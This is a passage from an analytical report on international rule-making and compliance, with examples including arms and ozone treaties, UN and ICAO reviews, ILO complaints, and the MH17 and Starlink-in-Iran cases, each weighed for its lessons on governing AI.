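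States can also take a blocked text to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Five days later the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3. It took effect in December 2014, after 50 states had ratified it. Russia never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify.

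The Assembly also adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after India blocked it in Geneva in August 1996. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of China, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The drafters wanted to ensure that the treaty would cover every state with significant nuclear technology, but the requirement allows any one of the 44 to keep it from taking effect.

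The 163 states could try this with autonomous weapons. They would probably get a treaty, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

### A divided vote on AI

In February 2026, only two states voted against appointing the AI Panel's members. In late November, 57 states in the General Assembly's Second Committee voted against Russia's draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release, reports 79 votes in favour and 47 abstentions, while Russian reports such as Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) give 42 abstentions. Under either count, the draft won 58% of the yes and no votes.

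Many opponents did not object to the Panel or the Dialogue. In February, Australia, Canada, Norway and the EU joined in a statement welcoming the Panel, according to the United Nations, but in November they voted against a text supporting it. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

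The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the need for a vote showed there was no consensus. Russia replied that its text did not create duplicate processes, and Cuba said developing countries needed a real part in setting the rules for AI.

Some states outside the Western group also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue. Governments could meet this objection, unlike the arguments over procedure, by paying for delegates to travel to New York.

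The full Assembly should be able to adopt the draft in December by a simple majority. But 57 governments, including those of many countries with advanced AI industries, would then have opposed a text meant to support the UN's work on AI. Since the resolution would not be binding, its influence would depend largely on how many states back it. Consensus was also becoming harder to reach on other subjects. The committee held recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved, including one on sand and dust storms that the United States opposed because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

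### A protocol that one state ended

The Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspections to verify that states comply. In 1994 its parties set up a group to write a binding protocol that would fill this gap, and the group began work in 1995. By spring 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted some visits to them, and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. A small new organisation would have run the system.

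The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the measures would not catch cheats but could expose secrets of American companies and biodefence programmes, and that no amendment would fix this. The other governments chose not to finish the protocol without the country with the largest biotechnology industry. At the Review Conference in December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year to avoid complete failure.

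The American objection had some technical merit. A laboratory can quickly grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria in equipment that also makes vaccines, so an inspector might find nothing even if a state was cheating. Iran and several other states were also obstacles, since they wanted the protocol to loosen controls on exports of biological equipment. But the other governments were still bargaining over those points in July, when the American rejection ended the talks. The parties have not negotiated a verification treaty since.

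Critics of an AI agency raise the same concerns about secrets and detection. The history of the biological weapons talks suggests that a frontier AI treaty could fail over inspectors' powers, even after years of drafting. It also suggests that negotiators should find out early whether the leading power will accept any inspection, since the biological weapons group spent six years on a text before it received a clear answer.

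### A rule without enough ratifications

Even when states agree on a text, it may not become a binding rule. The London Protocol of 1996, which restricts the dumping of waste at sea, is open to all states. In 2007 its parties became concerned about companies' plans to add iron to the ocean, which makes plankton grow and may draw carbon dioxide out of the air. In 2012 a project put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the sea off western Canada. In 2013 the parties adopted an amendment that would ban ocean fertilisation except for legitimate research with a permit, and would allow them to add other forms of marine geoengineering later.

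The amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the parties have formally accepted it. Ten years after its adoption, that meant 36 of the 53 parties, but only six had accepted it: Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Governments had already adopted non-binding resolutions on the subject in 2008 and 2010, so they may have felt little urgency, and waiting carries no penalty. Meanwhile the technology has spread beyond iron. In 2022 the parties chose four more techniques for study, including one that brightens clouds over the sea so that they reflect more sunlight.

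The same treaty can also change quickly. In November 2006 its parties amended an annex to let states store carbon dioxide under the seabed, and the change took effect 100 days later. Annex changes bind every party that does not object within that time, whereas the 2013 amendment cannot take effect unless enough governments accept it. Negotiators of an AI treaty could put capability thresholds in an annex of this kind, although a state could still opt out of any threshold.

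### How the ozone treaty kept up

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example that supporters of universal rules can cite. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments began negotiating the protocol in December 1986 and adopted it nine months later. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed on the first day, but by 2009 every UN member had joined.

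The Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because the protocol lets them tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of both developed and developing countries can bind all parties. In practice they have agreed on these changes by consensus, but any government that considers holding out knows that the others can outvote it.

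The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol also gave states reasons to join. Parties restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the protocol, developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. When the parties extended the treaty to a new group of chemicals in 2016, they required only 20 ratifications for the amendment to take effect, rather than two-thirds of the membership. It took effect in January 2019 and binds only the states that ratify it.

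An AI treaty could adopt all of this. The power to adjust limits would be especially useful, because a computing limit could not keep up with better training methods if dozens of parliaments had to approve each change.

But the ozone talks had political advantages that AI talks lack. The United States, a leading producer of CFCs, wanted the treaty. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. No government thought CFCs would decide a war. The United States now leads the opposition to global rules on AI, and both it and China see AI as a source of military and economic power.

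### What would settle the question

In these cases, who objected mattered more than how many states took part. Iran, North Korea and Syria delayed the Arms Trade Treaty by five days. The United States ended negotiations on the biological weapons protocol, and a few military powers have held up a treaty on autonomous weapons for years. A small state loses most of its influence once it is outvoted, but a great power can still make the treaty much less useful by staying out.

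To show that wide participation is itself the obstacle, critics would need a case in which the United States and China supported a text and other states stopped it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence against them, because smaller states changed the superpowers' draft without stopping it. Washington and Beijing have not yet brought an AI text to the UN. If they put their incident channel into a written agreement and offered it to all states, the time the others took to accept it would directly test the critics' claim.

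Supporters would also need to show that a rule made by a majority can change the conduct of a powerful state that voted against it, and the record on landmines supports this only partly. The autonomous weapons talks should provide better evidence in 2028. If the experts recommend a binding protocol and the United States or Russia blocks it, the other governments will have to choose between voluntary guidelines that include the main military powers and a treaty that leaves them out.

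## Do reviews without penalties change what states do?

Whether the talks on autonomous weapons end in a treaty or in voluntary guidelines, governments will want to know if others follow it. The easiest way to find out is a compliance review that carries no penalty. Supporters think regular reviews improve conduct, because a government that must explain itself every few years has a reason to do better. Critics think governments learn to write good reports and otherwise carry on as before. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton wrote in 2013 that human rights reports "often don't seem to lead to results that matter". Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, call this skepticism an informal consensus that nobody had tested.

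The Human Rights Council, ICAO, the ILO and UNESCO all run reviews without penalties. The reviews differ in who checks a government's account and in what others do with the result.

### Governments questioning governments

The Universal Periodic Review of a state begins with three documents: the state's own report, a UN compilation of findings by its experts and committees, and a summary of submissions from campaign groups and others. Other governments can send questions in advance. The state's delegation then meets them in Geneva for three and a half hours, of which it has 70 minutes to speak. Any UN member can speak and recommend changes. The state then decides which recommendations it accepts and which it only notes, and the Council adopts the outcome. The next review should examine what the state did about the recommendations it accepted.

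All 193 UN members completed the first three rounds of the Universal Periodic Review, according to Xinhua's *UN urges U.S. to re-engage in human rights review process after no-show* (2025). But the sessions are crowded. The average state received 111 recommendations in the round that began in 2008 and 210 in the one that began in 2017, according to Lane's *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (2026). Gianni Magazzeni, a former UN official who ran the review, estimates in the book's foreword that about 105 governments make recommendations to each state. If they share the 140 minutes available to them equally, each has 80 seconds.

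States accepted 73% of recommendations in each of the first two rounds and 75% in the third. These rates look high partly because many recommendations would require little change. In the third round, states accepted 96% of recommendations to continue something they were already doing, but only 52% of those to take a specific action. By Lane's figures, recommendations for specific action made up 37% of those states received and only about a quarter of those they accepted. Follow-up between reviews is voluntary. Only 89 states have ever sent a mid-term progress report, and 26 have done so in all three rounds.

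A state with enough friends can also fill much of its own review with praise. At China's 2024 review, 36 states sent advance questions, up from 9 in 2009, but China persuaded many states to praise its record, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's UPR*.

States can raise technology in the periodic review. In 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, Brazil and Germany recommended that the United States respect the right to privacy when it intercepts communications. But by Lane's count, technology is not among the five most common themes of recommendations in any UN region in any of the three rounds. Women's rights, children's rights and treaty ratification dominate. Paraguay received 210 recommendations in 2021, and none dealt specifically with the internet and human rights, according to APC, a network of digital rights groups that had submitted a report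 on online violence against women. The review covers so many subjects that it leaves little time for AI, and governments would have to choose to raise it.

### When a state stays away

In August 2025 the United States told the UN's human rights office that it would not take part in its next review, and it did not attend the session in Geneva on 7 November. The Human Rights Council adopted a decision on "non-cooperation", urged the country to return and moved the review to 2026, according to Raja (2025), in *UN*. A State Department spokesperson said the country would not accept lectures from Council members such as Venezuela, China or Sudan. TRT World's *US becomes second country, after Israel, to boycott mandatory rights review* (2025) quotes a Western diplomat who called the absence "a blessing in disguise for nervous NATO allies", since they no longer had to comment on President Trump's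 record.

The United States stayed away again on 10 November 2026. The Council's president closed the session after a few minutes, and only the Netherlands, Cuba and Spain spoke, according to ABC Color's *La ONU reprocha a EEUU su negativa a someterse a su examen* (2026). The Council by consensus regretted the "continued non-cooperation" and set a third date, in the session of 18 to 29 January 2027, according to RTTNews' *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026).

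Waiting worked with Israel, which missed its review in early 2013 and attended one ten months later. But no state had refused twice until the United States did. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) argues that another postponement without consequences invites other governments to treat the review as optional. It calls for the UN's human rights chief to brief the Council on the United States in March 2027.

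The Council could also hold the review without the Americans. Campaign groups had sent nearly 200 submissions, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that relayed reports by Reuters and CBS News. The UN's Committee Against Torture, a body of independent experts, has begun to examine states that never sent a first report under the convention against torture. An absent government is then still reviewed but loses its chance to reply. Under the Council's current practice, a government can stop the procedure by not attending.

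### Scoring aviation regulators

ICAO audits the regulators that oversee airlines, airports and air traffic control. It chooses which states to audit partly by risk, then sends auditors with a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight elements, from aviation law to the correction of safety problems. ICAO publishes each state's score, which is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. To close a finding, the state must correct the fault and show ICAO the evidence.

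The average safety oversight score of 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, but the gains were uneven. ICAO put the world average at 69% in 2025.

| What ICAO checks | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
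| Authorities and their funding | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and approvals | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Correcting safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores for laws, institutions, staff and guidance rose by 9.6 points on average, but scores for licensing, inspection and the correction of problems rose by only 3.7. This partly supports the critics, because a government can pass a regulation once but has to pay and support its inspectors every year. However, scores also fall, so the audits do not simply reward paperwork. In 89 repeat audits, 50 states gained an average of 20.8 points and 39 lost an average of 15.3.

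ICAO cannot fine a state or ground an airline, but other governments can act on its audit findings. Under the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, states need not recognise another state's aircraft and crew certificates if that state falls short of ICAO's minimum standards. The auditors' most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", relates to a state's oversight and does not necessarily mean that its airlines are unsafe, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. In 2015 the auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines, and Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the finding in October 2017. Thai airlines wanted to fly abroad, so the government had a commercial reason to satisfy the auditors.

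The weakness of ICAO's audits is their pace. In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audit activities, recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that rate it would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members once. The audit programme's new head, Serkan Simitcioglu, wants ICAO to consider an expiry date for old results. Aircraft change slowly enough that a ten-year-old audit still has some value, but an audit of how a country oversees frontier AI could be out of date within months.

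### Reports to the ILO's experts

A government that ratifies an ILO convention must regularly submit written reports on its law and practice, and unions and employers can comment. An independent committee of about twenty lawyers compares these accounts and publishes its criticisms by country. For example, its 2026 report commented on how Nepal applies the convention on the right to organise, according to Diplomat Nepal's *ILO calls for continued alignment of Nepal's labour laws with international standards* (2026). Each June a conference committee of governments, unions and employers calls about two dozen governments to answer in public for the most serious cases.

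In November 2025 the ILO's Governing Body decided to replace separate reports on each convention with one report on each of 15 themes, starting in 2027, according to *The Future of Reporting* (ILO, 2026). Most governments had no regular reports to send in 2026, though first reports on newly ratified conventions were still due. Governments will be able to read one another's reports once the experts have examined them, unless the sender restricts access.

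This system may soon cover a duty on automated decisions. On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193 on work through digital platforms by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. Governments cast only half the votes, and employers and workers cast the rest, so the result does not show how many states will ratify. The convention covers drivers, couriers, online freelancers and others who work through platforms, whether or not the law treats them as employees.

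Ratifying states must make platforms inform workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a decision that seriously harms them. If the system withholds their pay, suspends them or removes them from the platform, they can ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*.

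A review can clarify a rule even when it can't enforce it. For example, the phrase "appropriate human involvement" is vague, and a platform might claim that a clerk who approves hundreds of dismissals an hour is enough. The ILO's experts could say that this isn't enough when they comment on a government's report, and other governments and courts could then use their reading.

De Stefano calls the convention a major legal development, but he is not a neutral observer because he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* is more cautious and stresses that its effect depends on ratification. The ILO can ask states that have not ratified a convention to report on it, but those states have no duty to apply it. The convention also does not cover warehouse workers whose employers use the same software outside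 a platform, or regulate how developers train the underlying models.

### UNESCO's questionnaire

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation covers AI much more broadly. It calls on governments to assess the effects of AI systems, protect privacy and keep humans responsible, and it opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to report on how they apply its recommendations, and members chose to report on this one every four years. The secretariat sends out guidelines, governments describe their own measures, and the secretariat combines the answers into a report for UNESCO's General Conference. The secretariat also helps governments assess how ready they are to govern AI.

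Unlike the ILO, UNESCO has no outside experts who question governments closely, and unlike ICAO, it does not score them. A government that uses AI to watch its population writes its own account of that surveillance. The questionnaires can still collect useful examples of laws and policies, especially for countries that are writing their first, but they are a poor way to find out who is ignoring the recommendation. The United States, which produces the most notable AI models, will no longer have to report once it has left UNESCO.

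### What studies have found

Creamer and Simmons tested the critics' view using the Convention against Torture. Parties must report every four years to the Committee against Torture, which questions them and publishes recommendations. The study followed 154 states between 1988 and 2014 and compared each state's history of reviews with a score for how well it protected people from killing, torture and arbitrary detention. The score is measured in standard deviations from the average for all states and years.

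Simply comparing states that report with those that don't would mislead, because governments that already want to improve may be more willing to report. Creamer and Simmons therefore estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in a given year, based on its wealth, institutions, past conduct and other factors. They then gave more weight to states whose history of reviews was unexpected. For example, a poor state with weak institutions that reported anyway would count for more than a rich state that was likely to report.

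A single review had almost no detectable effect, but each additional review in a state's history was associated with a score about 0.235 higher two years later. Argentina's score rose by a similar amount, 0.267, between 2004 and 2005, while its new president was removing authoritarian officers from the army and police. The effect is modest but not trivial, and the estimate assumes that the model captures most of the differences between states. If the states that reported scored more than about 0.1 higher for some reason the model missed, the result would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

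Creamer and Simmons think reviews work mainly by informing people at home. The committee typically received more than five alternative reports from campaign groups and others for each government report, and in Latin America newspapers and legislators took up its findings. Such pressure is weaker where governments jail their critics. Autocracies often report to the committee but tend to hide their failings. By the end of 2017, 25 of the convention's 162 parties had never sent a report.

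Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) gives more support to the sceptics. It examines how governments in 145 countries behaved between 1975 and 2000 after the UN, campaign groups or the news media publicly criticised them for abuses. Governments often continued some abuses or made them worse, even when they reduced others. Some held fairer elections, for instance, while their security forces went on using terror against opponents.

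The studies are compatible because Hafner-Burton examined public condemnation, which a government can dismiss as hostile, while Creamer and Simmons examined a regular procedure that the government had agreed to. The benefit they found appeared only after several rounds, which is a reason for caution about relying on such reviews for AI. A review that needs three or four rounds of four years each would take more than a decade to show much effect.

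### Why cause is hard to show

Even finding out what states have done about a recommendation is difficult. UPR Info, a group that tracks the Universal Periodic Review, examined first-round recommendations in 165 countries and judged that states had fully or partly carried out 48% of them about two years later. The Universal Rights Group, a research institute in Geneva, examined 74 countries and put the figure at 68%. Lane explains that UPR Info relied mainly on campaign groups, while the Universal Rights Group used governments' own later reports. The Universal Rights Group also looked about two years later than UPR Info did, so states had more time to act.

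Neither figure shows that the review caused the change. A government might repeal a harsh law because a court ordered it to, voters demanded it or it had always planned to. Lane criticises studies that count every change after a recommendation as a success of the review.

ICAO's rising scores raise a similar problem. A state with an unusually bad audit is likely to do somewhat better next time even if the audit changes nothing. ICAO audits risky states more readily, so this effect could explain part of the average gain of 4.9 points between audits.

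Accidents are an even rougher measure. ICAO credits its audits with helping to make flying safer, but it also credits better technology and other safety measures. In 2025 fatal airline accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. Accidents would be a worse measure for frontier AI, because records of serious incidents cover only a few years and companies decide which incidents to report.

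### What gives a review force

Thailand's case shows the most direct way a review can change what a state does. ICAO used a fixed standard, sent its own auditors and published a result that other governments could act on with little downside for themselves. Japan could refuse new flights on the grounds that it was protecting its own passengers, not punishing Thailand. The Committee Against Torture and the Universal Periodic Review have no such leverage and depend on pressure within the country under review.

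Governments could copy ICAO's approach for AI by auditing national regulators. Auditors would check, for example, whether a country requires tests before release, whether its inspectors can examine models, and whether it investigates incidents. The European Union might then accept another country's safety tests only if that country's regulator had passed the audit. Developers that wanted to sell in Europe would have a reason to press their governments to pass. The EU would find this condition hardest to apply to the United States, because European companies depend on American models and Washington could retaliate against European exports.

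Researchers could better test whether reviews cause change by using the order in which states are reviewed. The Human Rights Council partly drew lots to set the order of the first Universal Periodic Review, so early and late states should have been fairly similar. The ILO's new schedule is alphabetical. On child labour, states from A to F report in 2027, those from O to Z in 2028 and those from G to N in 2029. A country's initial is unrelated to how it treats children, so a study could compare the groups before all of them had reported. The cycle for more technical conventions lasts six years, which leaves longer gaps between the groups' reports.

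Reviews without penalties would deserve some of the credit if states reviewed early tightened their laws and hired more inspectors while similar states were still waiting for review. If the early states changed only their reports, the critics would be right. The American review in January 2027 will show whether the United States takes part. A third absence would matter most if other governments then began to skip their own reviews. They might, since *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) found that states are much more likely to report on torture when their neighbours do.

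## Complaints: can a body hear a case and act on it?

A complaint starts with an alleged breach, whereas a periodic review takes place whether or not a state has done anything wrong. Several bodies can decide a complaint even when the accused government refuses to take part, but few can force the losing state to comply.

Sceptics think hearing complaints is pointless or worse if the loser can ignore the ruling, because an ignored ruling shows everyone that breaking the rule has no consequences. Defenders reply that a ruling puts an official finding on record, which victims can cite for decades and other governments can treat as a reason to act.

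### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died, most of them Dutch. Russia denies responsibility, and in July 2015 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have set up a tribunal to try the suspects.

No state has a veto in the ICAO Council, whose 36 members run the organisation between assemblies. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the Council decides disputes about the convention that the states involved cannot settle by negotiation. Russia left talks with Australia and the Netherlands in 2020, and the two countries filed a complaint in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 bis, under which states must "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". Governments agreed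 on this article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner.

Russia first disputed the Council's jurisdiction, its legal authority to hear the case. The Council can decide questions about the aviation treaty but not about a war, and MH17 had come down in a war zone. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, had ruled on a related objection in 2020. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and they argued that Qatar's complaint was about a wider political dispute. The Court held that such a dispute does not stop the Council from deciding the part about aviation. In March 2023 the Council upheld its jurisdiction over the MH17 case, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*.

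Russia withdrew from the case in 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine, and the Council continued the case without it. On 12 May 2025 "a clear majority" of Council states found that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, according to the UK Government's *MH17*. Australia sits on the Council but could not vote, because Article 84 excludes the parties to a dispute. ICAO describes this as the first time the Council has decided the merits of a dispute between members. The decision also attributed the breach to a named state.

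The Council issued its written reasons on 30 June, and Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Russia challenged the decision on jurisdiction, law, facts and procedure (AP, 2025). It also said the Council had relied on investigations run by the Netherlands and facts supplied mostly by Ukraine, and it considers both countries interested parties, according to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*.

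The objection about evidence has some merit. Foysal (2025) explains in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* that the Council deferred to reports that the Netherlands, a complainant, had helped to produce. But Russia gave up its chance to contest them before the Council by leaving the proceedings. Foysal expects the Court to re-examine both facts and law, which it has never done in an appeal from the Council. The earlier appeals concerned only preliminary objections, and the Council had given no reasons that the Court could check.

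The appeal was still pending in December 2025. The Court took two years to decide the Qatar appeals, which raised fewer questions, so this one will probably take longer. Russia says the decision has no effect in the meantime, and Article 86 of the Chicago Convention supports this. It suspends Council decisions during an appeal, except those about whether an airline is following the rules.

A judgment against Russia would be final and binding. The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17* reports that Australia and the Netherlands have asked for an order that Russia negotiate with them, with the Council's help. If Russia refused, Article 88 would require ICAO's Assembly to suspend Russia's voting rights. The two countries could also ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but Russia could veto that.

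The ruling may matter more outside the legal process. The victims' relatives want any peace deal over Ukraine to include Russia's recognition of its responsibility for the attack, the Kyiv Independent reports. They can now cite a finding by an organisation to which Russia still belongs. Caspar Veldkamp, then the Dutch foreign minister, said he welcomed the decision first of all for what it meant to the relatives, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025).

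### Starlink in Iran

Iran has brought a case against two of the richest democracies, complaining that people in Iran use Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, without the government's permission.

Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, the treaty that governs the use of radio frequencies, requires anyone who runs a transmitting station to have a licence from the government of the country concerned. Starlink terminals transmit to satellites, so the rule covers them. Under Resolution 22, adopted by a conference of ITU members, a state where unlicensed terminals are operating must do what it can to stop them, and the state that registered the satellites must then cooperate "to the maximum extent possible". Norway is the registering state for most of Starlink's service in Iran.

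Iranian officials noticed the terminals in September 2022 and complained to the US communications regulator, the Security Council and other UN bodies, without success, according to Tech Policy Press. They then turned to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, twelve elected specialists who serve as individuals. The Board first considered the case in March 2023.

The Board asked Iran for proof, and Iran showed that a terminal could connect to the internet from its territory. SpaceX disabled the terminals Iran identified, but others kept working. Norway and the United States replied that customers' contracts already barred such use and that checking every terminal's location was not feasible. The Board did not believe that checking was infeasible, because users in Iran were receiving a warning in English and Persian, which suggested that the system could detect their location. Starlink had also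 disabled unauthorised terminals by location in other countries, including more than 2,500 in one area in 2025, according to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*.

In 2025 the Board found that Norway's duty to act did not depend on Iran tracking down individual terminals. It inferred from Resolution 22 that a state must have its operator use any available means, including switching terminals off remotely. Norway replied that no such requirement appears in the text. The United States accused the Board of rewriting what governments had agreed. According to the ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026), it pointed out that unauthorised terminals are on the agenda of the next radio conference, in 2027, and argued that governments would not be negotiating over a duty that already existed.

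The American argument is serious, because the Board did fill a gap in the text. But on Norway's reading the rule would do very little, since a government cannot find tens of thousands of portable dishes one at a time. The Board also had trouble deciding who was responsible. For two years it pressed the United States as well as Norway, then concluded in November 2025 that an "associated" state has no duties under the regulations. Four months later it included the United States again, noting that the country had itself registered satellites that support Starlink.

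In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was not complying with its obligations. Iran wanted it to start suspending Starlink's frequencies, but the Board concluded that it had no authority to do so. Neither Norway nor the United States replied to Iran's next submission. In July the Board repeated its requests and confirmed that it would report the problem to the 2027 conference, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026).

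Those who value state consent see Iran's request as ordinary. Every government licenses the transmitters on its territory, and if Norway can ignore that rule in Iran, other states can do the same in Norway. Iran has since summoned the Norwegian ambassador and handed him a formal protest, according to Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway’s inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations*.

For those who value access to information, enforcing the rule would have helped a government silence its people. Iran shut down the internet on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. According to Tirone's *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law* (2026), an estimated 50,000 smuggled terminals let protesters keep coordinating. Five days after the shutdown, Iran published a letter to the ITU that accused "terrorist groups" of using them. ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom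 in Iran, replied in its *Review of the Islamic Republic of Iran’s letter* (2026) that no credible independent source had reported attacks by such groups. ASL19 also presents the Board as siding with Norway, but the Board's own record shows the opposite.

Iran has the better reading of the radio rules, but following them would probably have harmed Iranians. The Board applies the Radio Regulations and had no way to weigh that harm against them. It could not consider whether the blackout breached the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek and receive information and which Iran has ratified.

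After failing to get Starlink switched off, Iran jammed it. An Iranian official claims to have disrupted about 80% of Starlink's data traffic during the unrest, according to Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*. An ITU official told the Board that jamming reception within a country's own territory is not, strictly speaking, against international law. Iran's failure to get Starlink switched off may also discourage governments from giving the ITU new tasks. De Selding, in *On Starlink in Iran & Russia jamming of European satellites*, thinks the ITU would struggle to regulate space debris.

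### The ILO's last resort

The ILO has heard complaints for longer than ICAO or the treaty bodies, and its procedure has more stages. A union or employers' association can file a "representation", a claim that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified. The ILO's Governing Body appoints three of its members, one each from governments, employers and workers, to examine the claim. Once Convention No. 193 on platform work takes effect, unions could file a representation against a ratifying state that let platforms dismiss people by algorithm without the required human review.

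Article 26 of the ILO's constitution provides for a more serious kind of complaint. Another state that has ratified the same convention can file one, as can any delegate to the annual conference, including a union delegate. The Governing Body may then appoint a commission of inquiry, usually three independent experts, who gather evidence and recommend changes. The government has three months to accept the recommendations or take the case to the ICJ. If it does not carry out the recommendations, Article 33 allows the Governing Body to propose any action it considers "wise and expedient". The conference has acted under Article 33 against only two countries, Myanmar and Belarus.

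Twenty-five workers' delegates complained to the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1996 that Myanmar's army was forcing villagers to carry supplies and build roads. The government refused to let the ILO's commission of inquiry in, so the commissioners interviewed about 250 witnesses, mostly in neighbouring countries, and in 1998 reported widespread and systematic forced labour. In 2000 the ILO's conference used Article 33 of the ILO constitution for the first time. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure they did not support forced labour. Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and in 2007 agreed that victims could complain through that office without being punished. The ILO lifted its last measures in 2013, after a new government had banned forced labour.

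The ILO was not the only influence in this case, which defenders of complaints often cite. Western countries had imposed much harsher sanctions, and the generals had begun a political opening for reasons of their own. The improvement did not last. After the army seized power in 2021, the Governing Body appointed another commission, which reported in 2023 on forced labour and the persecution of unions. The conference applied Article 33 to Myanmar again in June 2025, and the army remains in power.

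The Belarus case supports the sceptics more strongly. Workers' delegates complained in 2003 that the government was suppressing independent unions, and a commission made twelve recommendations the following year. In 2007 the European Union withdrew trade preferences from Belarus because the government had not carried them out. The government still kept its controls. In 2022 it arrested union leaders, including a member of the ILO's Governing Body, and the Supreme Court dissolved the independent unions. The conference did not use Article 33 until June 2023, twenty years after the complaint.

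A complaint may have more effect before a ruling than after it. In 2014 delegates filed a complaint about the treatment of migrant workers in Qatar, which was preparing to host the 2022 football World Cup. The Governing Body repeatedly put off appointing a commission, and in 2017 it closed the case after Qatar agreed to a reform programme with the ILO. Qatar later dropped the rule that most workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Qatar had far more to lose from bad publicity than Belarus did, so it is hard to tell how much the complaint procedure contributed.

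The ILO can also hear some cases without the accused state's specific consent. Its Committee on Freedom of Association takes complaints about union rights against any member, even one that has not ratified the relevant conventions. The United States has ratified neither of the two main conventions, but the committee has examined many complaints against it.

### When one person complains

In the cases so far, governments or organisations brought the complaint. Eight of the UN's human rights treaty bodies, committees of independent experts that each oversee one treaty, can also hear complaints from individuals. The best known is the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

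Anyone who claims to be a victim can file a complaint, even if they are not a citizen of the state concerned, and someone else can file for them with their consent. But the state must have accepted the complaints procedure separately from the treaty. More than 110 states have done so for the Human Rights Committee. China and the United States have not accepted it for any of the committees.

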